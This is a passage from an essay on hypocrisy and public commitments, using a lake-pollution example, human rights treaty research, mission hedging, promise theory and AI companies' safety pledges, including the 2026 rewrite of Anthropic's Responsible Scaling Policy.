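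People accused of hypocrisy are also tempted to abandon a good principle rather than follow it, because that is easier. Gaukroger (2022), in *We're being too hard on hypocrites*, describes long-time vegetarians who ate meat while staying in a country with few alternatives. Some kept eating meat after they came home, so they became more consistent by giving up their principle. Isserow and Klein hope that fear of being called hypocrites will make people less quick to condemn others. O'Brien and Whelan think it may instead make them stop paying even lip service to the right views. Feminists and other critics of the status quo are most at risk, since they have to live under the arrangements they oppose.

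O'Brien and Whelan doubt that a charge of hypocrisy can persuade people whom no argument about the issue would persuade, because people who agree that hypocrisy is bad still disagree about who is guilty of it. When Larry Craig, a senator from Idaho who had supported anti-gay measures, solicited sex in a men's bathroom, his supporters could see a man who had failed to live up to a good principle, while his critics saw proof that he had never believed in it. Similarly, Runciman says that Thomas Hobbes claimed to hate Presbyterians for their hypocrisy but may have thought them hypocritical because he already hated them.

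Some apparent hypocrisy also comes from compromises that democracy needs. Tillyris (2015), in *The Virtue of Vice*, argues that politicians depend on allies whose aims they don't share and whom they may despise, so they couldn't work together without some dissembling. This argument defends politeness towards a coalition partner better than it defends deceiving the public. Tillyris concedes that disguising vice as virtue makes injustice harder to detect, and he doesn't defend politicians who lie about abusing public funds.

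O'Brien and Whelan recommend finding out what the person has actually done wrong and criticising that. Suppose a politician wants to abolish private schools but sends her child to one. She may be lying about her views, or she may be weak-willed. Or she may think that parents can do the best for their children until the state schools improve, in which case there may be no inconsistency. (They don't think that she must always explain herself, since the explanation might expose her child's private life.)

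Piovarchy replies in his paper on bad feminists that we should try to make our accusations more accurate, rather than make fewer of them. He distinguishes people who accuse too readily, people who accuse accurately, and people who hesitate so much that they fail to accuse real hypocrites. False accusations have two main causes. Some accusers think that any mismatch between words and actions is hypocrisy, and they could learn otherwise. For instance, a politician who votes for a weak bill because a stronger one can't pass isn't betraying her values. Others lack facts about the case and should look for more before accusing anyone.

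Piovarchy also thinks silence does harm. People who only pretend to be committed can, if nobody exposes them, enjoy the esteem that a movement has earned and take positions they shouldn't hold. Those who are committed then waste their time on unreliable allies, and may eventually stop trying to cooperate. A false accusation does harm too, but a person who is committed will usually find it easier to clear her name than one who isn't. He accepts that lip service is sometimes better than open wrongdoing, but says that people rarely have to choose between the two.

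O'Brien and Whelan would welcome more care in accusing people of hypocrisy, but they think even careful accusations would distract from the issue. This seems right about a debate whose only purpose is to decide whether the cap would work. But voters and allies also listen to debates to find out whom they can trust, as Piovarchy points out, and a speaker's conduct is relevant to that.

The forum post *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy* argued that people throw away a lot of good advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. One commenter answered that someone who urges a difficult virtue on everybody but doesn't practise it gets the status of a virtuous person without the effort. The post's author then conceded that hypocrisy is a special problem when the speaker is proposing a norm, because pointing out the hypocrisy may be the only way listeners can show that the norm is self-serving. Campaigners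 are always proposing norms, so the concession applies to them.

An owner could serve both purposes by telling the council, "He told me that the limit would help the fish, and he is paying a lawyer to stop it." The council would then know how far to rely on him and would have no new reason to doubt the waste cap. Calling him a hypocrite would add little, except to encourage the council to ignore his speeches. If nobody has to rely on him for the cap, she can reasonably wait to tell the council until the limit comes up for a vote.

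### How words can bind a speaker or replace action

Whether to tolerate lip service also depends on what it leads to. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". His *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995) discusses negotiators who disguise self-interest, for example by presenting their threats as something else. In public debate, people with selfish aims usually have to defend them with principles, and Elster thought this restrained them.

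First, a speaker who has invoked a principle can't easily drop it when it starts to work against him. The bottler demanded the cap for the sake of the fish, so his opponents can quote his own speeches when he fights the water limit. If he had said he wanted the cap because it would hurt his rivals, they would have nothing to quote. Second, a principle that fits the speaker's interests too perfectly convinces nobody. An owner who discharges 39 tonnes a year can't credibly say that fairness requires a limit of 40. To sound impartial, she has to propose something slightly against her own interests, and the others benefit from that even if she is insincere.

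This only works if people remember what the speaker said and can embarrass him with it. Where nobody checks, words can take the place of action. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt policies and departments because outsiders expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. This ceremonial conformity brings them legitimacy and money. When a policy would get in the way of the work, organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the policy on paper, avoid inspecting what people do, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

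In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations can't meet all the demands they face, so they may satisfy some groups with talk, others with decisions and others with actions. He thought that promising an action could make it less likely, because the people demanding it have already received something. For example, if a factory announces that it will be clean in fifteen years, parents whose children swim nearby may stop coming to council meetings.

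An organisation can say one thing and do another even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose the tannery belongs to a large company. Its environment manager tells the town that the company puts the lake first, and she believes it, because her own department does. The plant manager has a production target to meet and has never made any promises about the lake. The finance director rejects the filters because they won't pay for themselves within three years, which he requires of every purchase.

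On Kittay's account, there seems to be no hypocrite here, though on Isserow and Klein's the company has still lost its moral authority about the lake. It is harder to say whom to blame. The directors are the best candidates if they know about both the speeches and the pipe and leave things as they are because both are useful. They may never have lied, but they could quickly end the mismatch.

### The evidence from human rights treaties

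Many governments that torture people have ratified treaties against torture, so these treaties are a rough test of whether lip service restrains those who offer it.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) was an early large test of that question. It used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than countries that hadn't. But after Hathaway controlled for other influences on governments' behaviour, ratification often went with a worse record than expected. She suggested that governments get credit for the position they take by ratifying, and that because hardly anyone monitors them, this credit can relieve the pressure for real change. This is close to what Brunsson would predict.

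In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999. They also found that ratifying human rights treaties didn't reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it, and they described many ratifications as window dressing. But countries with stronger links to international civil society had better human rights records. They called this the "paradox of empty promises". The treaties did little directly, but they helped make human rights a standard that activists could use against governments, including those that had signed without meaning it.

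In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons separates governments that ratify human rights treaties sincerely from those that do it for show. She argues that treaties work mainly inside a country, by putting issues on the legislature's agenda, giving people grounds to sue, and encouraging them to organise. She therefore expects them to matter least in stable democracies, where people already have most of these rights, and in stable dictatorships, where nobody can safely demand them. Her statistics broadly fit this, with the clearest improvements in countries between the two.

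Leaders are occasionally held to a treaty they signed for show. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988. In 1999 the British House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity from extradition over torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds, but he had lost his freedom for a while because of his government's lip service.

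The early findings relied on scores that researchers had given countries, based largely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the American State Department. Christopher Fariss questioned these scores in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), arguing that these monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse. A country that tortured fewer people each year could therefore keep the same score. More countries had ratified by the later, stricter years, so ratification would look less effective than it was. When Fariss used a statistical model that allowed the standard to change, the relation between ratifying the torture convention and respecting human rights became positive.

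This hasn't settled the matter. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov showed that Fariss's model relied heavily on records of rare mass killings. They replaced its data on more common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they treated all the indicators similarly, they found no improvement.

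These studies don't establish that insincere ratification makes governments worse, or that it generally makes them better. Simmons's findings suggest that lip service does good where people can hold the speaker to it. If so, the case for tolerating lip service depends, awkwardly, on people complaining about it. The treaties help because lawyers and activists keep pointing out that governments don't do what they signed. These critics want the government to keep its word, whereas someone who shouts "hypocrite" in a debate often wants the speaker to be quiet. O'Brien and Whelan's argument is good against complaints meant to silence the speaker, but it gives us no reason to stop demanding that governments keep their word.

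### Rewarding some kinds of hypocrisy

In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* (2024), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes selective tolerance of hypocrisy by AI laboratories. Critics often call laboratories hypocritical for publicly describing AI as an extinction threat while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critch thinks these attacks can reduce humanity's chances of survival if critics don't distinguish between different ways of saying one thing and doing another.

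A laboratory is not hypocritical if it says that nobody should be allowed to build AGI without regulation and therefore doesn't build it. In *reformative* hypocrisy, it says the same but builds AGI openly while working for regulation. In *erosive* hypocrisy, it also builds openly, but says that regulation is hopeless and doesn't try to bring it about. Critch considers this worse, even when it is honest, because it weakens the idea that there should be rules at all. *Dishonest* hypocrisy is worse still and has two forms. A laboratory may speak against AGI while secretly building it, or it may build AGI openly and call for regulation while secretly working to confuse or subvert that regulation.

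Critch doesn't assume that abstaining is best. A reformative laboratory can take money and influence from the activity it wants to restrain and use them to restrain it, and its products help show that the technology is powerful enough to need rules. The strength of this argument depends on how much the laboratory diverts. A laboratory that spends a thousandth of its income on campaigning for rules, and most of the rest on AGI, has diverted very little. Abstaining might also have achieved something, if others would have replaced little of its work.

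Critch advises rewarding honesty only when it comes with real work for reform. He admits that dishonest hypocrisy can pass for reformative hypocrisy for a long time. A laboratory that secretly undermines regulation makes the same speeches and builds the same systems as one that wants it. The difference shows in how each acts on a particular bill, such as which amendments it requests and which lobbyists it pays. If a dishonest laboratory admits its dishonesty and calls for reform, Critch would reward that too, to give it some reason to stop pretending.

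Several commenters objected that reformative hypocrisy isn't hypocrisy. One compared it to supporting higher taxes without donating money to the government. Another said that a person can sensibly act one way under the existing rules while trying to change them to require the opposite. Critch had partly conceded the point by saying that the term arguably shouldn't apply. The commenters seem right about a laboratory whose non-compliance is principled, but Critch's definition doesn't require it to be. A laboratory could meet the definition and still call its rivals reckless for building the same thing, or fail the cost test by hoping for rules that would place no burden on it.

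Critch's categories also fit a single person better than a company. A laboratory's policy staff may sincerely want a law that its lobbyists are trying to weaken, just as the tannery's environment manager sincerely believes in her speeches. Outsiders who meet the policy staff may correctly conclude that the staff are sincere, but they would learn more about the laboratory by asking who can overrule the staff and how often that happens.

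## Hedging against the failure of the rule

Someone who campaigns for a rule seldom knows whether she will get it, and she has to make plans in the meantime. *Hedging* here means preparing in case the rule is never adopted. (The word can also mean wording a promise so that it binds less.) The factory owner may keep her pipe open partly because, if she closed it and the council then rejected the cap, she would have damaged her business for very little.

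Critch's post *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* classified the hypocrisies of AI laboratories. One commenter replied that "hedging is not hypocrisy" and compared it to playing on two levels, where the best strategy sometimes combines moves that look like opposites.

Playing on two levels and hedging are both defensible, but for different reasons. Another commenter gave two examples of two-level play: staying in a rat race because that is best for each person in it, while arguing for its abolition, and defecting in a prisoner's dilemma while offering like-minded players a way to cooperate. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated.) The lake owner does much the same if she keeps polluting but offers to stop when the other nine do. She might do this even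 if she knew how everything would turn out, because even if the cap were certain to start in January, her rivals could still take her December orders if she stopped polluting before then.

Hedging makes sense only because the owner doesn't know how the council will vote. A family can campaign against building on a flood plain and still buy flood insurance. They hope there will be no flood, think there may be one, and have to buy the policy before they find out. Similarly, the owner must order filters and sign contracts before the vote, so she looks for a plan she could accept whether or not the cap passes. She can consistently want the cap and fear that it will fail, and both give her a reason to act.

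But unlike flood insurance, which doesn't cause floods, her open pipe harms the lake. The town can hedge without any mismatch by building a plant to purify its drinking water. Her hedge is to do what the cap would forbid, so it needs a better justification. What she is insuring also matters. Staying open protects her income, which is an ordinary motive and may be a good one. But if she claims to keep polluting for the sake of the fish, she has to show that the fish do better that way.

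### Whether the lake gains

Suppose the cap would prevent all 100 units of harm that the ten factories cause. Displacement is 0.8, so the owner prevents only 2 units if she stops alone. The council will vote once. If she keeps operating and campaigns for the cap, it has a 40 percent chance of passing, which would prevent 40 units of harm in expectation.

If she stops polluting, the lake gains 100 units if the cap passes and 2 if it fails. Stopping might reduce her influence, because the factory's profits pay for the campaign and the other owners listen to her as one of them. If the chance of the cap passing falls to 30 percent, the expected gain is 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 31.4 units, which is less than the 40 expected if she keeps polluting. But stopping might instead convince the council that she is serious and that filters are affordable. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected gain is 50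 + 0.5 × 2 = 51 units, and her hedge leaves the lake 11 units worse off.

The case for the hedge therefore depends on how much stopping would hurt the campaign. If stopping made no difference to the vote, the lake would gain 41.2 units, slightly more than if she carried on. To justify carrying on, she needs to believe that stopping would lower the chance of success by more than about 1.2 percentage points, to below 38.8 percent.

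Her calculation should also include the cost of filters, 5 units per factory. The cap then brings the ten owners a net benefit of 50 units, and stopping alone brings a net loss of 3 if the cap fails. On these figures, stopping is worthwhile overall only if it raises the cap's chance of success to about 43.4 percent. Between 38.8 and 43.4 percent, stopping would help the fish, but the filters would cost more than that help is worth.

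An owner with almost no hope of success can't use this defence. If the cap has a 2 percent chance of passing, campaigning while she continues to pollute prevents 2 units on average, but stopping would prevent 2 units for certain, even if it ended the campaign. Below 2 percent, stopping is always better for the lake. She may still object that filters are too expensive for such a small benefit, but she can't claim to be protecting her influence over the vote.

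Owners have an incentive to believe the 30 percent story. She could check it by asking the undecided councillors whether her filters would change their votes, and by working out how much of the campaign's budget comes from her profits. If her profits pay for only a few leaflets and three councillors say they want to see a working filter, she should fit one.

### Investing in what one opposes

A hedge can also be designed to help the cause. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, asked how much a charitable foundation should invest in companies whose activities it fights. Campaigners usually tell foundations to sell such shares, while some foundations keep a "firewall" between their investments and their charity and seek the best returns. Roth Tran proposed *mission hedging*, which means deliberately holding more of the objectionable company than an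 ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, an anti-smoking foundation's tobacco shares go up, so it has more money when it needs more. If smoking declines, the foundation has less money but also less work to do.

In her model, the foundation first chooses its investments. Then some event changes both the harmful activity and the value of the shares, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. The benefit of moving a dollar from an ordinary share to a tobacco share is roughly:

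covariance of (value of a dollar to the mission, extra return on tobacco) + average value of a dollar to the mission × average extra return on tobacco

The covariance is positive if tobacco does unusually well when money would do the most good. This requires a dollar to achieve more when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work proportionally, as when an advertising campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit and so helps more people when more people smoke.

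*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt 2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the idea with a climate charity that has a million dollars. A diversified portfolio earns it 50,000 dollars a year. Fossil fuel shares earn 10,000 if warming is mild and 60,000 if it is severe. The two cases are equally likely, so the shares earn only 35,000 on average. But 1,000 dollars buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. The charity can therefore expect to save 3,050 years of healthy life with fossil fuel shares and 2,750 with the diversified portfolio. In the formula, earning more when money does more good adds 1,125 years, and the lower average return subtracts 825.

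The result depends heavily on assuming that money does ten times as much good in the hotter world. If it did less than four times as much, the ordinary portfolio would do more good. A commenter who tried some estimates thought the real effect was probably very small, and Hillebrandt allows that very severe warming might leave little that money could do. The shares may also pay out at the wrong time. If new wells make oil cheaper, people burn more of it while oil companies may earn less. Mission hedging is coherent, but a foundation would need to know a good deal about the industry it invests in before relying on the strategy.

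### Complicity and divided interests

An anti-smoking foundation that owns tobacco shares isn't necessarily breaking its own rule, since it tells people not to smoke and has said nothing about shares. Its conduct would conflict with its advice if it also told everyone to divest. In *Mission insurance* (2019), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Roth Tran says she isn't arguing against divestment in general. A university has no particular mission to fight climate change, so it gains nothing from an oil hedge and may reasonably sell its oil shares in protest. A climate charity could encourage the university to sell while keeping its own oil shares as a hedge, provided it would accept the same reason from any other climate charity.

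Many people will still feel that the foundation is complicit in selling cigarettes. Roth Tran answers them with principles from a 1987 paper by William Irvine. One is that it is wrong to enable others to do wrong, unless refusing would have worse consequences. Irvine doesn't accept the excuse that an investor's own purchase is tiny, because the same purchase might do harm if everybody made it. Roth Tran replies that even together, foundations with the same mission probably own too little to help the companies they invest in. In one model she cites, green investors had to supply at least 20 percent of the money invested in a polluting firm before their leaving caused it to clean up. Foundations that share a goal can also agree to keep their combined holdings small.

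The argument is that if the foundation doesn't buy a share in a large tobacco company, somebody else will, and the company will sell just as many cigarettes. This fails where nobody else would step in. Hillebrandt gives the example of seed money for a start-up whose new tobacco product might never exist without that money. Hillebrandt also extends mission hedging to careers, suggesting that a person could work for a harmful company and use the position against it if it became especially dangerous. This is also riskier at a small firm that struggles to hire, because their work may be what keeps it going.

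Another objection is that the foundation profits from other people's wrongdoing. Irvine rejects the principle behind this objection, and it seems too broad, since it would also count against a doctor who earns a living treating cancers caused by smoking. But a founder whose parents died of lung cancer may find owning tobacco shares unbearable, and nothing in the model shows that she is wrong. She could instead buy shares that tend to rise with smoking, such as those of a company that makes related medical devices, and accept a less reliable hedge.

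The more serious problem is that the investment may weaken the campaign. Roth Tran mentions in a footnote that staff might fight an objectionable firm less hard if they know their salaries depend on its success. A foundation with 100 million dollars, 40 million of it in tobacco, would lose a fifth of its endowment if its campaign won a law that halved the value of tobacco shares. Although the foundation would need less money afterwards, its staff would still need their jobs. Even honest staff may come to see a compromise with the industry as more sensible.

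The factory owner faces the same danger even if she buys no shares, because she has more to lose from the cap as her business grows while she waits. She can reduce the danger by paying part of her profits into a fund that only the campaign controls. A foundation can reduce it by letting people with no stake in the endowment decide what its campaigners ask for.

### Telling a hedge from an excuse

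Almost anybody who breaks the rule she advocates could call her conduct a hedge, so one test is whether she called it that before anyone caught her. The council can then ask what she is preparing for and judge whether the preparation makes sense. Roth Tran advises foundations to explain their strategy publicly if people might mistake an investment for an endorsement. She also points out that openness can save them money. If investors know that higher tobacco profits will pay for a campaign that makes more smokers quit, the shares should fall, so a foundation may benefit from announcing its plan before it buys.

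Several comments on *Reformative Hypocrisy* discuss whether Elon Musk was a hypocrite to call for a pause in AI development while starting his own AI laboratory. One commenter, who believes Musk is causing vast harm, still thought the charge unfair, writing that it isn't so unreasonable to call for regulation, see that it isn't happening, and then try to build the technology in a better way. This would be a good defence of someone who waited to see whether regulation would happen. But Musk incorporated his company xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the open letter calling for the pause appeared, and the press reported it only in April. He had urged American governors to regulate AI years earlier, so he could say that he had already seen that effort fail. Even so, people who saw his signature on the letter in March would have wanted to know about the company.

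A genuine hedge also does not weaken the campaign. Suppose the owner builds a second production line in case the cap fails. If she then asks the council to exempt existing lines, she is weakening the cap to protect her hedge. Even if she asks for nothing, she may weaken the campaign if her new line frightens the other nine owners into expanding, because they then have more to lose from a cap.

It is harder to say how large the hedge should be. In a 2021 comment on Hillebrandt's post, Jonas Vollmer estimated what a donor worried about AI would gain by holding only AI shares. Assuming that money would be ten times as useful if advanced AI came soon, he found a benefit equivalent to an extra 2 percent a year. Michael Dickens adjusted the calculation for the greater volatility of such a narrow portfolio and got a loss of 1.1 percent, which became a gain of 24 percent when he assumed that money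 would be a hundred times as useful. For one set of assumptions, which he called fairly arbitrary, Dickens calculated that the best portfolio would have 8.2 percent in AI shares and the rest in the global market. A donor who puts everything into AI shares is probably betting on AI rather than hedging. Similarly, an owner who fears losing her customers before the vote has a reason to keep her present output, but not to double it.

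Finally, the hedge should shrink as the risk falls and end when the rule takes effect. In Roth Tran's model, a foundation that turns from smoking to obesity should move its hedge out of tobacco and into fast food and sugary drinks. The owner should likewise be able to stop polluting on the day the cap takes effect, so the contracts she signs before then matter. If she rents her extra machinery by the month and has agreed a price with the filter company, she can comply at once. But if she has promised a customer ten years of output that she can produce only without filters, she will soon return to the council to ask for a delay.

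## What a public commitment binds its maker to

If the lake owner cancels her contract with the filter company, she has to pay. But campaigners also say many things about their own future conduct that no contract covers. Suppose she tells a meeting of parents, "I promise to close my pipe by the first of May." She has given them a stronger assurance than if she had said that she plans to close it by then, or that she hopes to run a clean factory one day. Saying that all ten factories ought to close their pipes by May, or that she will close hers if five of the others do, would be different again.

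A *promise* entitles the parents to expect the pipe to be closed on 1 May and to complain if it is open, even if another month of production would be very useful to her. A *declared intention* entitles them only to assume that she is telling the truth about her plans and will tell them if those plans change. If she changes her mind in March and says so, she has disappointed them but probably hasn't wronged them. An *aspiration*, such as having a clean factory one day, entitles them to expect some effort but no particular result. A *recommendation* about all ten factories shows what she thinks the rule should be, but not yet what she will do about her own pipe.

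A *conditional commitment* is a promise that takes effect only if something else happens. If someone promises to stop polluting once five others have stopped, she may keep polluting until then, but she must be honest about how many have stopped and must not talk the fifth out of stopping.

Companies tend to use the word "commitment" for all five, so their audiences have to work out which one they have been given.

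### Why a promise binds

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the value of assurance. Suppose the owner deliberately leads the parents to expect that she will close the pipe, knowing that they want to be sure of it, and both sides understand what she is doing. On Scanlon's account, roughly, she must then close it unless they let her off or she has some special justification. Warning them that she won't is not enough, because they wanted the pipe closed.

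Scanlon distinguishes this from a weaker duty. Anyone who has intentionally or carelessly led others to count on something must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing out as a result. If a family rented a cottage by the lake because the owner had mentioned her plans, she can meet this duty by warning them while they can still cancel, or by paying for the cottage.

Other philosophers think a promise transfers a right. In a 2008 paper, Seana Shiffrin argued that a person who promises to do something gives up her right to do otherwise and hands it to the person she promised. After the meeting, the parents rather than the owner decide whether she can run her pipe in May, which is why they can release her from the promise and she can't release herself.

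The two accounts differ about what she owes a father at the meeting who has heard her speeches before and doesn't believe her. He feels no assurance and makes no plans based on her promise, so on Scanlon's account it is hard to say what she owes him in particular. If promises transfer rights, she owes it to him to close the pipe, as she does to everyone else in the room.

Public pledges don't fit either account very well. A company that posts a policy on its website hasn't addressed anyone in particular, and it has nobody to ask for release. On Scanlon's account, though, people have a complaint if they wanted the assurance and the company knew they did. Pledges that their maker may revise raise another problem. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. If the owner may rewrite her pledge whenever she likes,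 she has kept most of the right to decide. But if she has also promised to announce any change before acting on it, the parents know that the pipe is closed as long as they have heard nothing.

### When circumstances change

The Roman philosopher Seneca said he would keep a promise to go out to dinner if it was cold, but not if it was snowing. Most promises have unspoken limits like this, and people argue about whether a particular difficulty is serious enough to excuse breaking one.

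An English court decided such a case in 1903. C. S. Henry had agreed to pay 75 pounds for rooms overlooking Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession didn't take place on the agreed days, and the court held that Henry didn't owe the 50 pounds he hadn't yet paid. Both sides had understood that the rooms were for watching the procession, and neither had accepted the risk that the king would fall ill.

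A change therefore seems to release someone from a promise if it defeats the purpose both sides had in mind and isn't a risk the promise was meant to cover. If the filter company's warehouse burns down in April, the owner may miss her deadline, but she still owes the parents filters when she can get them. She has no such excuse if a rival cuts his prices, because everyone knew that competition would make it tempting to keep polluting, and that was one reason the parents wanted a promise. She also has no excuse if she caused the difficulty herself by spending the filter money on a new production line.

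An owner with a good excuse should still tell the parents as soon as she sees the problem coming, while they can make other plans. She should give her real reason so that they can judge whether it releases her from her commitment. She should also repair what she can, perhaps by closing the pipe at weekends or paying for the children to swim somewhere else.

### Wording that binds less

The owner can also hedge her wording. She might promise to make every reasonable effort to close the pipe, or to close it once the waste becomes dangerous.

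Such qualifiers can be honest. If she doubts that the filters will arrive in time, she should say so, and the parents will rely on her less. But a qualifier misleads when most listeners hear a promise and only a careful reader notices the exception. An escape clause for floods weakens the pledge only a little, while one that applies whenever she thinks a rival is being careless leaves almost nothing of it. And if she never defines "dangerous", she will have to decide what it means when the answer could cost her a month's income.

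The commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 contained several such hedges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that these covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which then included OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could sign and then release a model no better than GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it. The eight companies that signed in September accepted a wider scope, which covered any model more powerful than their own best one. But all of them also committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and it is hard to imagine what would break such a commitment.

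### "If others do too"

In the earlier lake example, with no displacement, each owner who fits filters pays 5 units and avoids 1 unit of harm for every factory that fits them. If five factories take part, their owners break even, and if six do, each owner is 1 unit better off. So an owner can safely promise to fit filters if at least five others do.

But the word "do" is ambiguous. If it means that the other five must already have fitted their filters, all six owners could wait for one another for ever. If the others only need to have signed the same promise, all six are bound once the sixth signs. The Paris climate agreement also depended on enough others signing up. It took effect in November 2016, a month after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined. Somebody still has to check that those who sign comply, because each of the six owners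 on the lake would still gain 4 units by cheating.

A conditional pledge can also commit its maker to almost nothing. This happens if the owner promises to stop when all nine others do, knowing that one of them has sworn never to stop. It also happens if she promises to stop when she is satisfied that the others are serious, since she alone decides when that is.

What she will do while nobody knows how the others are behaving also matters. One owner might promise to keep her pipe closed unless she learns that others are polluting, and another might promise to close hers only once she learns that they have stopped. If both know exactly what the others are doing, they will behave the same way. If neither can find out, the first will keep her pipe closed and the second will leave hers open.

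### Anthropic's undertaking to pause

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter precautions than the one below (Anthropic 2023). Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but couldn't yet meet the safety requirements for that model's level.

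Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called its most immediate requirements "difficult, binding constraints". A footnote added that if other companies had dangerous models, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have them too. Anthropic didn't say what AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) would require, but it committed to writing the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, that it was adopting these protocols "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable part. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

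Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some earlier promises are now only recommendations, such as security strong enough to stop a government stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it). Its future safety goals, including some earlier promises, go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on how dangerous it thinks its models are.

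Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post announcing the change. The thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question. Governments had acted slowly. The hardest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by giving ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy requirements, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

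Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe than if nobody had paused. In the lake example, this displacement would correspond to a *d* above 1.

### What the original had promised

Many people think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people had relied on its promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for anyone to trust AI companies in future. Some had accepted that Anthropic would build powerful models because they believed its policy would make it stop if it couldn't build them safely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in the same post that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a doubter that the conditions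 for pausing were "very clear". He now says he was describing where the lines were, not saying they would never move.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted there, says he never had the slightest faith in the policy, much like the sceptical father at the meeting. If Anthropic's promise transferred a right to the public, Anthropic broke its word to him too. On Scanlon's account, the people who did believe the promise have the strongest complaint.

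Anthropic's defenders can point out that it said in 2023 that the policy would evolve, and that it set up a formal process for changing it. The policy also had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the American government for regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that all Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that it gave the impression of a binding pledge and did not correct it.

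The clause doesn't seem to settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, because an exception for extreme emergencies is much narrower than a refusal to pause unless others do. Anthropic itself writes in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had previously committed to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Competition doesn't seem like a change in circumstances that would release Anthropic from its pledge, since the 2023 footnote shows that it had already considered a race to the bottom. The lack of government action is a better excuse, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time the hardest safeguards came due. But it didn't make the pledge conditional on that help.

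The timing counts partly in Anthropic's favour. It did introduce ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although in the same month it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its security had to prevent. It withdrew the pledge before judging that any model had reached a level whose safeguards it couldn't provide, which was better than waiting until it had to pause. But it may have been close to that point. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy page that it had concluded Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its next threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to be sure. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

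Early notice of a change would be most of what Anthropic owed if it had only declared an intention, but it would not be enough if Anthropic had made a promise. Someone who promises to lend you her boat in August and changes her mind in June has still broken her promise, even if you have time to find another boat. It seems fairest to say that Anthropic largely kept its promise about ASL-3 and broke one about higher levels, though it had never specified the terms of that second promise.

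Breaking the pledge may still have been right. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that dropping it was correct, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Williams and Freund are milder in their judgment, which they reach by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer something else, which they think was best. They were more worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies by then, would weaken theirs in response without offering anything in exchange.

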